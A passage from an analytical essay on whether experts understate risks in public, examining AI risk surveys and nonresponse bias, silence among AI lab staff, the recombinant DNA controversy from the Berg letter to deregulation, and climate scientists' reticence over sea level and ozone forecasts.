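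The panel considered 24 kinds of risk. It estimated that 18 of them each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments took no further precautions. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons. With cost-effective precautions, that estimate fell to 12%.

These figures measure something different from AI Impacts' much less alarming 5%. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. A single hurricane can cost more than $100 billion. In forecasting tournaments, estimates for much larger disasters, with around 800 million deaths, ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% over the same period.

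The choice of experts also matters. Saeri and colleagues looked for people who knew about the harms of AI, and each person rated only the risks they knew well. Of the 826 invitations the researchers could track, 163 led to a completed survey. They found other panellists partly through a public self-nomination form. They acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. They reply that the panel's averages were within a factor of ten of figures from forecasting platforms, which is not very close.

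Many of the panellists signed the published paper as authors, while others chose to stay anonymous. Those who signed were evidently willing to be associated with its call for urgent action, but readers cannot tell which ratings were theirs. If they rated the same risks again under their own names, comparing the two sets of ratings would measure the gap between what they think and what they say almost directly, at least for people who are already comfortable sounding worried.

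The evidence about the heads of AI companies is only anecdotal. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that its journalists privately ask almost every AI leader they meet which risk worries them most, and nearly all name a deadly pathogen made with AI's help. According to Axios, they say this in public too, but more carefully. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and the AI chiefs of Microsoft and Meta had recently signed an open letter about this danger. Their private and public statements seem to differ more in tone than in substance, though a conversation with a reporter is not very private, and an executive may have reasons to sound frank in one.

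### The people who do not answer

Most of the experts whom these researchers invited did not reply. The response rate was 23% for the IPCC authors, about 10% for Field's survey and under 8% for that of O’Donovan and colleagues. If worried people are more likely to answer than others, or less likely, the results will mislead. Let s be the share of respondents who are worried, and let r be how many times as likely a worried person is to respond as anyone else. The true share is then

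s / (s + r(1 − s))

In the NLP survey, 36% of respondents thought an AI catastrophe was plausible. The true share would be 22% if people with this view were twice as likely to respond as their colleagues, and 53% if they were half as likely.

Researchers can correct for some differences between the people who answer a survey and the wider group. When Wynes and colleagues adjusted their results to match all IPCC authors by gender, continent and speciality, the average predicted year for reaching net zero moved only from 2090 to 2088. But the adjustment cannot correct for unrecorded differences, such as a tendency for the most pessimistic scientists to ignore the invitation.

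Field suspects, as do Saeri and colleagues, that concerned people were more likely to take part in their surveys. But a researcher who fears her employer's reaction may not trust a promise of anonymity, so an anonymous survey could miss the people whose hidden concerns it is meant to uncover. Similarly, three of the health researchers Kempner contacted refused to take part because they feared a subpoena.

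Low response rates are less of a problem when a survey compares named and anonymous answers. If researchers randomly assign people to answer by name or anonymously after they have agreed to take part, and few then drop out, the two groups will have a similar mix of eager and reluctant people. The survey might still misjudge how worried the field is, but it would fairly estimate how much being named changes participants' answers.

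### Reports of staying silent

Experts may never say in public what they say in surveys. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They overwhelmingly opposed AI researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. That does not show how many would object publicly if a colleague or employer took on such work. Some might keep quiet out of fear, but others might prefer to refuse the work themselves or complain to a manager.

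Evidence from inside AI companies bears more directly on silence, but it is limited. In 2024 Perrigo, in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, described a government-commissioned report that found significant concern about safety among staff at some of the leading companies. The report's co-author told Perrigo that the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a paper that argues for new legal safeguards, reports that anonymous surveys indicate a fear of retaliation. Concern and fear together make silence likely, but neither source measures how many people have kept quiet for these reasons.

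*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports survey results that Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, announced in October 2026. Of the AI workers surveyed, 82% said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned a fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% a fear of losing equity.

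The result deserves little weight. A marketing agency benefits from a figure that makes headlines, and nobody can judge the 82% without knowing how many people the agency asked and how it found them. "AI workers" could mean researchers at a leading laboratory or people who add chatbots to shopping websites. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so it would count an engineer who kept quiet about a chatbot's poor arithmetic. Many people in any industry have probably kept a concern to themselves in a meeting at some point, and a comparison with another profession, such as accounting, would show whether AI is unusual.

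Employees who stay silent in meetings may still speak out as part of a large group. Fortune reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter of concern. Granovetter's model would predict something like this, because a person who would never object alone may be willing to sign after hundreds of others have.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees, is running a more careful survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI is asking them what concerns they could raise, what stops them and how their companies deal with those they do raise. Coventry University's ethics board has approved the questions. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results yet.

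Protecting the survey's respondents makes it harder to check who they are. Nobody has to name an employer, so AIWI plans to catch impostors with trivia questions that only an insider could answer. AIWI promises to collect no metadata but also says it will monitor metadata on how people complete the survey, which may put off the most cautious employees. Employees with a grievance also have more reason than their contented colleagues to spend fifteen minutes on the questions.

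## Recombinant DNA: an early warning and the retreat from it, 1973–1982

Surveys seldom record the views of the same experts before and after a warning starts to work against their interests, but the history of recombinant DNA allows that comparison. In 1974 a group of leading biologists publicly warned about their own experiments. Politicians then began to write laws, and by 1978 several of the biologists were saying that they had exaggerated the danger.

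Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources, often different species. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make it with restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular points. One of them, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends that attach to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. A biologist could use it to splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, then put the plasmid into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which would copy the gene whenever it divided. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put its genes into *E. coli*. Because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, bacteria that escaped might settle in people's intestines and spread cancer, though nobody knew whether this could happen.

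### From a telephone call to a moratorium

Mertz described her plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, a 31-year-old microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object. Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) reports that Pollack later called the state of tumour-virus research a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Fredrickson directed the NIH during most of the controversy, so he had a stake in how people remembered it. Berg was indignant, as Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) recounts, but he consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment.

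Raising such concerns was harder for a junior scientist. In August 1971 Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the NIH, gave a talk at Cold Spring Harbor about hybrid viruses he was studying. Afterwards James Watson, the laboratory's director and a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, complained that Lewis had not shared the viruses and listed ways of forcing him to. Lewis replied that they might be hazardous and that he wanted anyone who received them to agree to take precautions. He sent samples the next month but kept pressing his superiors about precautions, which the NIH eventually adopted.

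Berg arranged a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses, held in January 1973 at Asilomar on the Californian coast. The hundred or so scientists who came found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in humans. Several million people had received polio vaccine containing SV40, and the available records showed no change in their cancer rates. Many participants worried that new safety requirements would use up research money.

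That June, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described how he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids with EcoRI. Somebody called out that they could now combine any DNA. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards, and the next morning the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into them. They also voted to publish their letter, by 48 to 42 according to *Altered Genes, Twisted Truth* by Druker, a campaigner against genetically modified food. If the figures are right, nearly half of the voters opposed making the warning public, when no politician was threatening them.

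The academy asked Berg to lead a committee, and he met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, reportedly said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. The Berg letter followed in July. It had eleven signatories, including Watson, Boyer and Cohen, and asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. The letter also asked the NIH to draw up guidelines and called for an international meeting. Berg and Singer (1995) recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that many scientists were dismayed, but everyone observed the moratorium.

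### What made it possible to speak early

The signatories said that nobody knew whether recombinant DNA was dangerous. This was hard to dispute, and they could say it without accusing any colleague of recklessness. Scientists could sign in good conscience whether they were frightened or thought the risk was probably tiny.

The signatories were also eminent. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky as saying that the list "reads like a Who's Who in molecular biology". Morris's model of reputation would predict eminent signatories, since listeners were unlikely to mistake them for cranks. The concern had started with a graduate student's summer course and a 31-year-old instructor, but it became a public warning only after senior scientists took it up.

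A joint moratorium also removed much of the penalty for stopping, since a scientist who stopped alone could expect to be overtaken by others. While Mertz's experiment was on hold, for example, John Morrow, another student in Berg's laboratory, worked with Boyer and Cohen without Berg's knowledge. In the summer of 1973 they put frog genes into *E. coli*, the first time anyone had cloned DNA from a vertebrate.

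Many of the scientists also hoped that restraining themselves would keep others from restraining them. Watson later wrote that the leaders of the field had never intended to let the general public decide. "We did not want our experiments to be blocked by over-confident lawyers," he explained, in a passage that Druker quotes. This gave biologists a selfish reason to issue a warning, but only a limited one, addressed to other biologists, about a problem biologists could solve. This incentive differs from the one critics usually have in mind when they accuse experts of raising alarm for money.

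### Asilomar and what it left out

The international meeting took place at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the guests, about 150 scientists from the leading laboratories, some 90 of them American. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the scientists that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

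For most of the meeting the participants could not agree. Watson wanted to lift the moratorium with or without guidelines, and complained that nobody could measure the risks. On the last evening several lawyers explained that scientists might be personally liable for an accident, which "put the fear of God into the audience", as Berg recalled. The organisers worked late into the night and in the morning proposed four levels of risk, each with its own precautions. One precaution, which Time's *Doomsday* described as "biological containment", was to use *E. coli* strains so weakened that they would die outside a test tube. Nearly everyone accepted the proposal. Watson, Cohen and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg voted against it, according to Grace.

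Fear for their own interests seems to have made these scientists more cautious, since the talk of lawsuits ended a deadlock that three days of technical argument had not. Self-interest can therefore favour either caution or reassurance, depending on whether a scientist expects to be blamed for an accident or for a delay.

Asilomar became a model for other fields, including AI, where a 2009 panel imitated it. But the organisers had kept several large subjects off the agenda, including biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Berg and Singer say that they left out ethical questions deliberately, partly for lack of time and partly because the applications were speculative and far off. That defence is reasonable, but the omission also suited scientists who wanted to keep control, because biologists could claim expertise in containing bacteria but not in the ethics of eugenics.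 Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at Asilomar, told the scientists that they were not competent even to weigh the risks of experiments against the benefits, because that was "a social decision".

Mertz had worried about the omitted subjects from the beginning. As a student at MIT she had taken a course with the biologist Ethan Signer, who taught that gene manipulation might be used for eugenic and military purposes. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), her concerns about the ethics of genetic engineering led her to leave for England after her doctorate and study tumour viruses by other methods. This was a clear selection effect, because the person whose plan had set off the discussion left this line of research, and the group that remained was, on average, a little less worried.

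### Cambridge and Congress

The scientists thought they had reassured the public, but the newspapers responded with scare headlines. On 23 June 1976 the NIH issued its guidelines, which went further than Asilomar by banning the release of any recombinant organism into the environment. The guidelines were not legally binding, but a laboratory that ignored them could lose its federal funding.

On the same day, a public dispute began in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments. The mayor, Al Vellucci, suggested that the scientists might produce an incurable disease or a monster. After a hearing, the city council voted for a three-month moratorium and set up a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board heard more than 100 hours of testimony, and on its advice Cambridge became the first city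 to pass a law on recombinant DNA. The law mostly turned the NIH guidelines into local rules.

This result supports the guidelines, because the residents had no grants or patents to protect and could have asked for a ban. But most of what they knew about the risks came from scientists, so their agreement was not a fully independent check.

Congress worried biologists more. In early 1977 Representative Richard Ottinger proposed to make the guidelines compulsory, with fines of up to $50,000 and prison sentences for breaking them. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission of 11 members, most of them non-scientists, to license laboratories. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills. Berg testified that controls on the content and methods of research would stifle creativity and put young scientists off the field. Kennedy eventually withdrew support for his bill, and none of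 the others imposed national restrictions.

The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and again in January 1980, when it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. In 1980 and 1981 it considered abolishing its advisory committee and making the remaining rules voluntary. The ethicist LeRoy Walters writes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that some of Asilomar's organisers supported these changes. The NIH kept the committee, but by about 1982 it had left most of its remaining oversight to local institutions.

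### Whether the bills changed what scientists said

Critics claim that biologists became less candid once legislation threatened their research. In some cases, the timing is consistent with this claim. Druker reports that as Congress took an interest, American biologists worried about falling behind countries with no restrictions, and that many publicly disowned their earlier caution.

Watson, the most outspoken of those who changed sides, is a poor example of a scientist whom politics made less frank. By the time of Asilomar, seven months after the Berg letter appeared and about two years before the main bills, he was already calling himself a "jackass" for having signed it. Hardly any new evidence about the risk had come in by then. He may simply have decided that protection against a danger nobody had demonstrated did not justify a delay of any length, an opinion he never hid.

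Berg is a more difficult case. In February 1978 he drafted a revision of the 1974 letter, which he never published. He wrote that more than 250 studies had shown "no indication of harm to humans or the environment" and that the past few years had "strikingly altered our assessment" of the risks. He also called the earlier fears exaggerated and argued against legislation. Another draft of the same argument was more guarded. It acknowledged that scientists still needed to study a wider variety of organisms, and called the original concern premature and "probably" unwarranted. Its several alternative endings differed over what the government should do instead of passing the bills. The people who prepared these drafts were plainly thinking about Congress as they chose how certain to sound. They may still have believed what they wrote, since people often write to politicians because they have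 become convinced of something.

The historian Susan Wright gives the best grounds for suspicion in *Molecular Politics* (1994). In 1976 and 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Bethesda, Maryland, and Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss the hazards of K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. Wright treats these meetings as a study in how a technical controversy ends. In her account, the specialists at Bethesda thought K-12 very unlikely to cause an epidemic, but in closed discussion they were less sure about other hazards, such as harm to laboratory workers. They still chose to focus on epidemics, partly because epidemics frightened the public. After Falmouth, the public heard that the experts unanimously agreed that K-12 could not be turned into an epidemic pathogen. Some participants objected that they had not agreed on whether K-12 might pass its new genes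 to hardier bacteria.

That last question was important because the Berg committee had raised it in its 1974 report, giving the example that *E. coli* might exchange the new DNA with other bacteria in the gut. Saying that K-12 itself cannot cause an epidemic answers only a narrower question. What the experts said in public therefore differed from what they said in private, less because anyone stated a false opinion than because they passed on only some of their opinions.

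Wright took part in the debate herself, speaking at the February 1976 hearing on the draft guidelines (*Susan Wright speaking at the February 1976 NIH Director's Advisory Committee Meeting*, 1976, archive item). Her larger argument is that too much scientific uncertainty persisted throughout these years for the evidence alone to explain why the controls were relaxed, and that the interests of leading scientists and industry have to be part of the explanation. A defender of the specialists could answer that they were sensible to deal first with the worst outcome, an epidemic, and that they were right about it.

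### The evidence that lowered the estimates

By 1978 biologists knew more than they had in 1974. Tests showed that bacteria with added DNA generally competed badly with their unmodified relatives. The laboratory strain K-12, descended from a sample taken from a patient in the 1920s, had adapted so much to the laboratory that it could not colonise a healthy human gut, and researchers had bred even weaker versions. Biologists had also begun to find that species exchange DNA in nature, which made the new combinations look less unnatural.

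The polyoma experiments tested the original fear most directly. NIH scientists put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into weakened *E. coli* and gave the living bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Because the result could have gone against the scientists, it is better evidence than reassuring opinions. But the experiments covered only one virus and a few laboratory strains, so they could not show what would happen with every other combination of DNA and bacteria.

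Berg's figure of 250 harmless studies was weaker evidence than it sounded. Suppose each study had a 1% chance of causing noticeable harm. The chance that all 250 would pass without incident would be

0.99^250 ≈ 0.08

or 8%. Such a record makes a 1% risk unlikely but does not rule it out, and by 1980 the NIH was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects, enough for about ten accidents at that rate. Also, the studies had taken place under the guidelines, which prohibited the experiments people feared most. A good safety record under strict rules cannot by itself show that the rules are unnecessary.

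Berg and Singer reported that by 1995 scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. They concluded that the people who had seen no risk at all in 1975 had been right.

That article also helps to test whether the earlier reassurance was sincere. If Berg and Singer had been hiding their fears from Congress, they could have admitted them once the bills were dead. Instead, by early 1979 Singer, one of the first to call for caution, was complaining that the NIH was too slow to relax its rules. Neither she nor Berg returned to the old warning in the decades that followed, when admitting to hidden fears would have done them little harm. They seem to have changed their minds, even if the bills led them to say so sooner.

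### The critics who did not change their minds

Several well-known scientists kept objecting. Erwin Chargaff, whose work on the chemistry of DNA had helped Watson find its structure, mocked Asilomar as the first time in history that "the incendiaries" had formed their own fire brigade. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at Caltech, feared the consequences of crossing barriers between species that evolution had kept apart. Jonathan King of MIT belonged to Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists and activists. Liebe Cavalieri, a cancer researcher in New York, took his criticisms to the press.

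The critics did get a hearing. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) lists Cavalieri and Signer as witnesses alongside Singer, Baltimore and Fredrickson. In Cambridge, the review board staged a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research. Sinsheimer was hardly an outcast, since he became chancellor of the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 1977, and King stayed at MIT.

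Their opponents could be scornful. Watson referred to "fringe groups", and Berg, on television with Signer in 1977, dismissed some of the arguments against the research as facetious. Druker also writes that the ecologist Philip Regal decided in 1983 to organise a review of the risks of releasing engineered organisms. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr encouraged him but warned, "They will try to crush you." This is Regal's own recollection, passed on by an ally, and it shows only what Mayr expected.

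All these critics were established. Chargaff was over 70 and had retired from his professorship, so he had few grants or promotions to lose. Their careers survived their attacks on the research, but that does not show whether a graduate student's would have. Lewis's meeting with Watson suggests that a student would have needed courage to try.

### Patents and the first companies

In November 1974, four months after the Berg letter and three months before Asilomar, Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique that Cohen and Boyer developed. Berg already knew about the plan. Yi writes that objections from other Stanford biochemists forced the university and Cohen to justify seeking a patent during a moratorium. Stanford argued that owning the technique would help it ensure that others used it safely.

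Later events gave this argument little support. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976 to make drugs with recombinant bacteria, and laboratories raced to clone the insulin gene. Researchers at Boyer's university broke the NIH guidelines during the race. Genentech's shares doubled in value as soon as they went on sale in October 1980, on the same day that Berg learned he had won a Nobel Prize.

Some biologists therefore had a growing financial reason to want the controls removed. Opponents noticed this at the time. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), an article in the magazine of Science for the People, drew attention to the pending patents. University patent officials were also following the bills. In August 1977, one at the University of Minnesota wrote to the chief patent lawyer for the NIH about which bill their efforts would be "best expended" on (Fornell, *Letter from G. Willard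 Fornell to Norman J. Letker*).

It is harder to show that money changed anyone's opinion of the risk. Cohen, who had a patent application pending, voted against the guidelines at Asilomar, but so did Watson and Lederberg. Berg, who knew about the patent, worked harder than anybody to get the guidelines accepted. Commercial interest probably affected the speed of deregulation after 1978 more than it affected the first retreat.

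Historians returned to the subject for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar meeting. In February 2025 some 300 people from six continents met there to discuss the future of biotechnology, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* in the Los Angeles Review of Books. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, points out that company representatives attended the 1975 meeting, which people often cite as proof that scientists can regulate themselves. Yi concludes that by the late 1970s arguments about safety were giving way to complaints about the effects of regulation and patents on competition and laboratory life. *Innovation biotechnology 50 years after Asilomar* draws the opposite lesson, treating half a century of safety as a reason for governments to regulate the technology more lightly.

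### The price of a false alarm

Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee set research back by "2 or 3 years at the most". He served three terms on that committee, so he may have been inclined to a low figure, and nobody can know how fast research would have gone otherwise. Some of the delay was avoidable. Walters thinks the main fault of the 1976 guidelines was the lack of a clear procedure for revising them, which made every proposal to relax them look like a violation.

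Even a three-year delay may have been reasonable. If biologists in 1974 had put the chance of a serious epidemic at 1%, a moratorium that would have prevented it was worthwhile provided the epidemic would have been more than 100 times as bad as the delay. An infectious cancer would probably have been that bad, though a few sick laboratory workers would not. The precautions had some value in any case. People in the field had been sucking up virus cultures through glass tubes by mouth, and Berg later thought that better laboratory safety was among Asilomar's most important results.

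The harm did not appear, but that does not vindicate everyone who said it wouldn't. Watson was right in 1975, but he had little evidence and was complaining that no one could measure the risk. The biologists who changed their minds in 1978 had a far better case, partly because of research done while the controls were in force. The outcome also does not excuse experts for not telling the public everything they thought. The specialists at Falmouth left the question of gene transfer out of their reassurance before they knew how things would turn out.

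Watson never forgave the episode, and called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" of which scientists should be ashamed. In March 1977, when the bills were pending, the journalist Jim Lehrer asked Berg whether he was sorry to have spoken out. Berg said that it had been right at the time but that he did not know what he would do if he had the choice again. He told a senator that the experience had been "nightmarish and disastrous". Yet as he grew older he became proud of Asilomar. His regret was strongest when the political consequences were most severe, and it faded after the bills failed. If he had regretted raising a false alarm, his regret should have deepened as the evidence of safety accumulated.

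## Climate science: restraint, retaliation and the record of predictions

Climate scientists have published numerical forecasts since at least the 1970s, so researchers can now check whether they understated the danger. James Hansen, a physicist who became director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in 1981, believes they did, at least about sea level rise.

In his 2007 paper on scientific reticence, Hansen recalls testifying in car manufacturers' lawsuit against California's air pollution regulator. He said sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The manufacturers' lawyer asked which glaciologists publicly agreed with him, and added, "Name one!" Hansen could not, although he had sensed deep concern in conversations and emails with scientists who studied the ice.

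Hansen blamed what he called the John Mercer effect. In 1978 Mercer, a glaciologist, warned that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen noticed that scientists who called his warning alarmist came to seem more authoritative than Mercer. Those who played down the danger also seemed to him to have more success getting grants. He admitted he could not prove any of this.

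Hansen used a simple illustration to show how far the sea might rise. Suppose melting ice sheets add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and the amount doubles every decade. By 2095 the total in centimetres would be

1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 + 256 = 511

or about 5 m. If the ice sheets kept adding 1 cm a decade, the total would be only 9 cm. But by 2025 the two forecasts would differ by a single centimetre (3 cm against 2 cm). A glaciologist who agreed with Hansen in 2007 could therefore expect to wait decades for proof, and in Morris's model of reputation an adviser in that position has the most reason to keep quiet.

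### What speaking out cost Hansen

In *Scientific Reticence*, Hansen (2017) describes how other scientists received his two most influential papers. The first, which he and six colleagues published in 1981, predicted that the 1980s would be the warmest decade on record and that warming would become distinguishable from natural variation in the 1990s. The *New York Times* put it on the front page, and Congress invited him to testify. But the climate scientist S. I. Rasool suggested that some researchers emphasised the worst case to impress funders. NASA had funded the work with a grant of $230,000 a year. The Department of Energy had promised to continue the funding but reversed its decision, and its managers cited published criticisms of the paper.

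This is Hansen's own account, and the managers may have sincerely found the criticisms convincing. One criticism was that temperature records contradicted the prediction that the poles would warm fastest. Hansen replied that the records confirmed it for the Arctic. Still, the episode is evidence against the view that raising alarm reliably brings in money, since Hansen lost a grant because of the paper that brought him publicity.

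The second paper appeared in 1988, when Hansen told the Senate that greenhouse gases were already affecting the climate. The following year *Science* reported on a climate conference under the headline "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". One participant told the reporter that in a secret ballot most people there would say that greenhouse warming had probably begun. Another objected to a scientist "telling Congress things that we are reluctant to say ourselves".

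The remarks suggest a gap between what scientists said in private and in public, but voting that something is probably true requires less evidence than telling Congress that it is happening. Hansen's colleagues may have agreed with him about the probability but disagreed about the standard of proof. His own 1981 paper had predicted a clear signal only in the 1990s, so his colleagues' hesitation in 1989 was consistent with that prediction.

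Ball (2007), in *When it's right to be reticent*, argues that Hansen could just as easily have been wrong in 1989, and that climate scientists can be proud of having waited. "Just as easily" seems too strong if most specialists would have backed Hansen in a secret ballot. Ball accepts that too much caution could delay a warning until it is useless. He thinks scientists should feel free to voice their hunches as individuals, but not on behalf of their field.

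Hansen's later disputes with journals were over the word "dangerous". In *Dangerous Scientific Reticence*, Hansen (2016) recounts submitting a paper on "dangerous" climate change to the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. An anonymous member of its editorial board told him to remove "normative" statements, meaning value judgements, and eventually said that "dangerous" was one. Hansen withdrew the paper and published it elsewhere about a year late. When he wrote for another journal that 2 °C of warming "is dangerous", the editor had him change it to "could be dangerous". Hansen complained that anybody could reach that conclusion with little or no research.

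The board member had a point, because whether a harm is bad enough to call dangerous is partly an ethical question. But if Rudner was right that scientists cannot avoid such judgements, the phrase "could be dangerous" also involves one, and readers learn less from it.

Hansen spoke out but kept his post through the early disputes and continued to publish. Losing a grant of that size might have ended a young researcher's career.

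Hansen's critics also had scientific objections. The climate model in his 1988 paper warmed by 4.2 °C when carbon dioxide doubled, while other evidence suggests about 3 °C. The world reached 1 °C of warming about five years later than the model did. In a 2016 paper, Hansen and colleagues warned that the sea could rise by several metres within 50 to 150 years. Critics called the paper's melting rates unrealistic. Hansen replied that the rates started from observations and that the paper included several speeds of growth. One reporter decided not to cover the paper after five of the six experts he consulted advised him against it.

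In 2017 Hansen also predicted that sea ice around Antarctica would expand over the next few years as meltwater cooled the ocean surface. The ice instead shrank to record lows in 2022 and 2023. One failed prediction does not refute the paper, but it suggests that some of the experts who doubted the paper had good reasons. Hansen wrote that he was "not convinced" that reticence fully explained their reaction.

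### Erring on the side of least drama

Hansen thought scientists were afraid of being wrong. Brysse and colleagues point out that this fear alone should make scientists avoid overestimates and underestimates equally. They suggest that scientists have a habit of erring on the side of least drama, demanding more evidence for alarming or surprising conclusions than for reassuring or familiar ones. They trace this habit to the value scientists place on restraint, objectivity and freedom from emotion. A dramatic conclusion provokes emotion, so it feels unscientific, and colleagues may trust its author less.

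The theory does not require political pressure. Brysse and colleagues found the same habit in the debate about whether a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs. No industry or government had a stake in the answer, but some geologists resisted the idea partly because it was so spectacular. One palaeontologist described his colleagues as following a "principle of minimum astonishment".

To see whether climate scientists really do underestimate, Brysse and colleagues reviewed comparisons of IPCC forecasts with later measurements:

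| Forecast | What happened | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 report: sea level rises by less than 2 mm a year | It rose by 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 | Too low |
| 2001 report: range of warming after 1990 | 0.33 °C in 16 years, in the upper part of the range | About right |
| Models in the 2007 report: loss of Arctic summer sea ice | By 2007 less ice remained than in the worst case | Too mild |
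| First report (1990): warming | Less warming than forecast | Too high |
| First report (1990): sea level | It rose by less than the middle forecast | Too high |

The IPCC's forecasts also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing Arctic soil could release, although this soil contains more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. By contrast, the IPCC was slightly more forceful about hurricanes than a later panel of specialists was.

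Brysse and colleagues conclude that climate scientists tend to underestimate climate change. Their evidence supports this for ice and sea level, but only weakly supports a general bias. The comparisons share much of their data, and several of the errors have a common cause. Scientists did not foresee how fast Greenland and Antarctica would lose ice, which is partly why the IPCC's sea-level forecasts were too low. A single mistake about ice could therefore produce several underestimates that look like the result of caution. Only three IPCC reports were old enough for one of the sea-level comparisons, and two of them forecast too small a rise. If errors were equally likely in either direction, there would be a 50% chance that at least two of the three forecasts were too low.

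Another of their examples was that carbon dioxide emissions had been following the highest of the IPCC's scenarios, which seemed to show that even the worst case had been realistic. This example is weaker now, because the IPCC has said that very high emissions have become less likely, although it does not rule them out.

### The ozone hole that did not appear

A false alarm in 1992 shows how scientists might learn to prefer underestimates. That January, NASA aircraft found high levels of chlorine monoxide, which helps destroy ozone, above the Arctic. The reactions also need sunlight, as well as clouds that form only in extreme cold. Sunlight would return in the spring, so if the cold lasted until then, the Arctic could lose much of its ozone. On 3 February NASA announced that an ozone hole might open within months.

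The late winter was warmer than expected, few clouds formed, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf to promote environmentalism, and even a scientist at another government agency implied the work was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases on the subject until it had "a complete story to tell".

NASA's chemistry was correct. In 2011, after an unusually long cold spell, an Arctic ozone hole opened that was comparable to some Antarctic ones. The scientists had warned of a real danger that depended on the weather, and critics treated the mild weather as proof of bad faith. Brysse and colleagues know of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for being too calm.

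Many ozone researchers later worked for the IPCC. One of them, Neil Harris, told Brysse that each IPCC report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He thought this was partly because the fossil fuel industry had vilified Ben Santer, who led the 1995 report's chapter blaming humans for global warming. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists sometimes expected the future climate to be worse than the IPCC's reports projected. These are two people's impressions, and the later poll in which IPCC authors guessed each other's forecasts found no hidden pessimism about temperature.

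### How the IPCC handled the ice sheets in 2007

The IPCC faced a harder problem in preparing its 2007 report. Satellites had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than they did in computer models. The models were evidently unreliable over periods of decades, but nobody had better ones.

According to Brysse and colleagues, the authors had at least four options. They could use the models anyway and explain the models' faults. They could make rough estimates by several simpler methods, most of which no journal had yet reviewed. They could add up the parts they understood and describe the total as a probable minimum. The fourth option, which they chose, was to add up those parts and assume that the flow of ice into the sea would stay roughly constant.

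The IPCC forecast that sea level would rise 18 to 59 cm by 2100, and noted that this range excluded rapid changes in ice flow. Journalists reported that the IPCC had lowered its forecast. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to 2 m.

Richard Alley, a glaciologist and one of the report's lead authors, said that he and his colleagues had "dug our heels in" because they did not know enough to give an answer. That was a respectable reason to leave out a number but a weaker one to reject the third option, because if the total had been called a probable minimum, planners would have known that it was more likely to be too low than too high. Even calling it a minimum required some judgement, since new findings about Greenland's glaciers, one of which had sped up and then slowed, seemed at the time to support caution.

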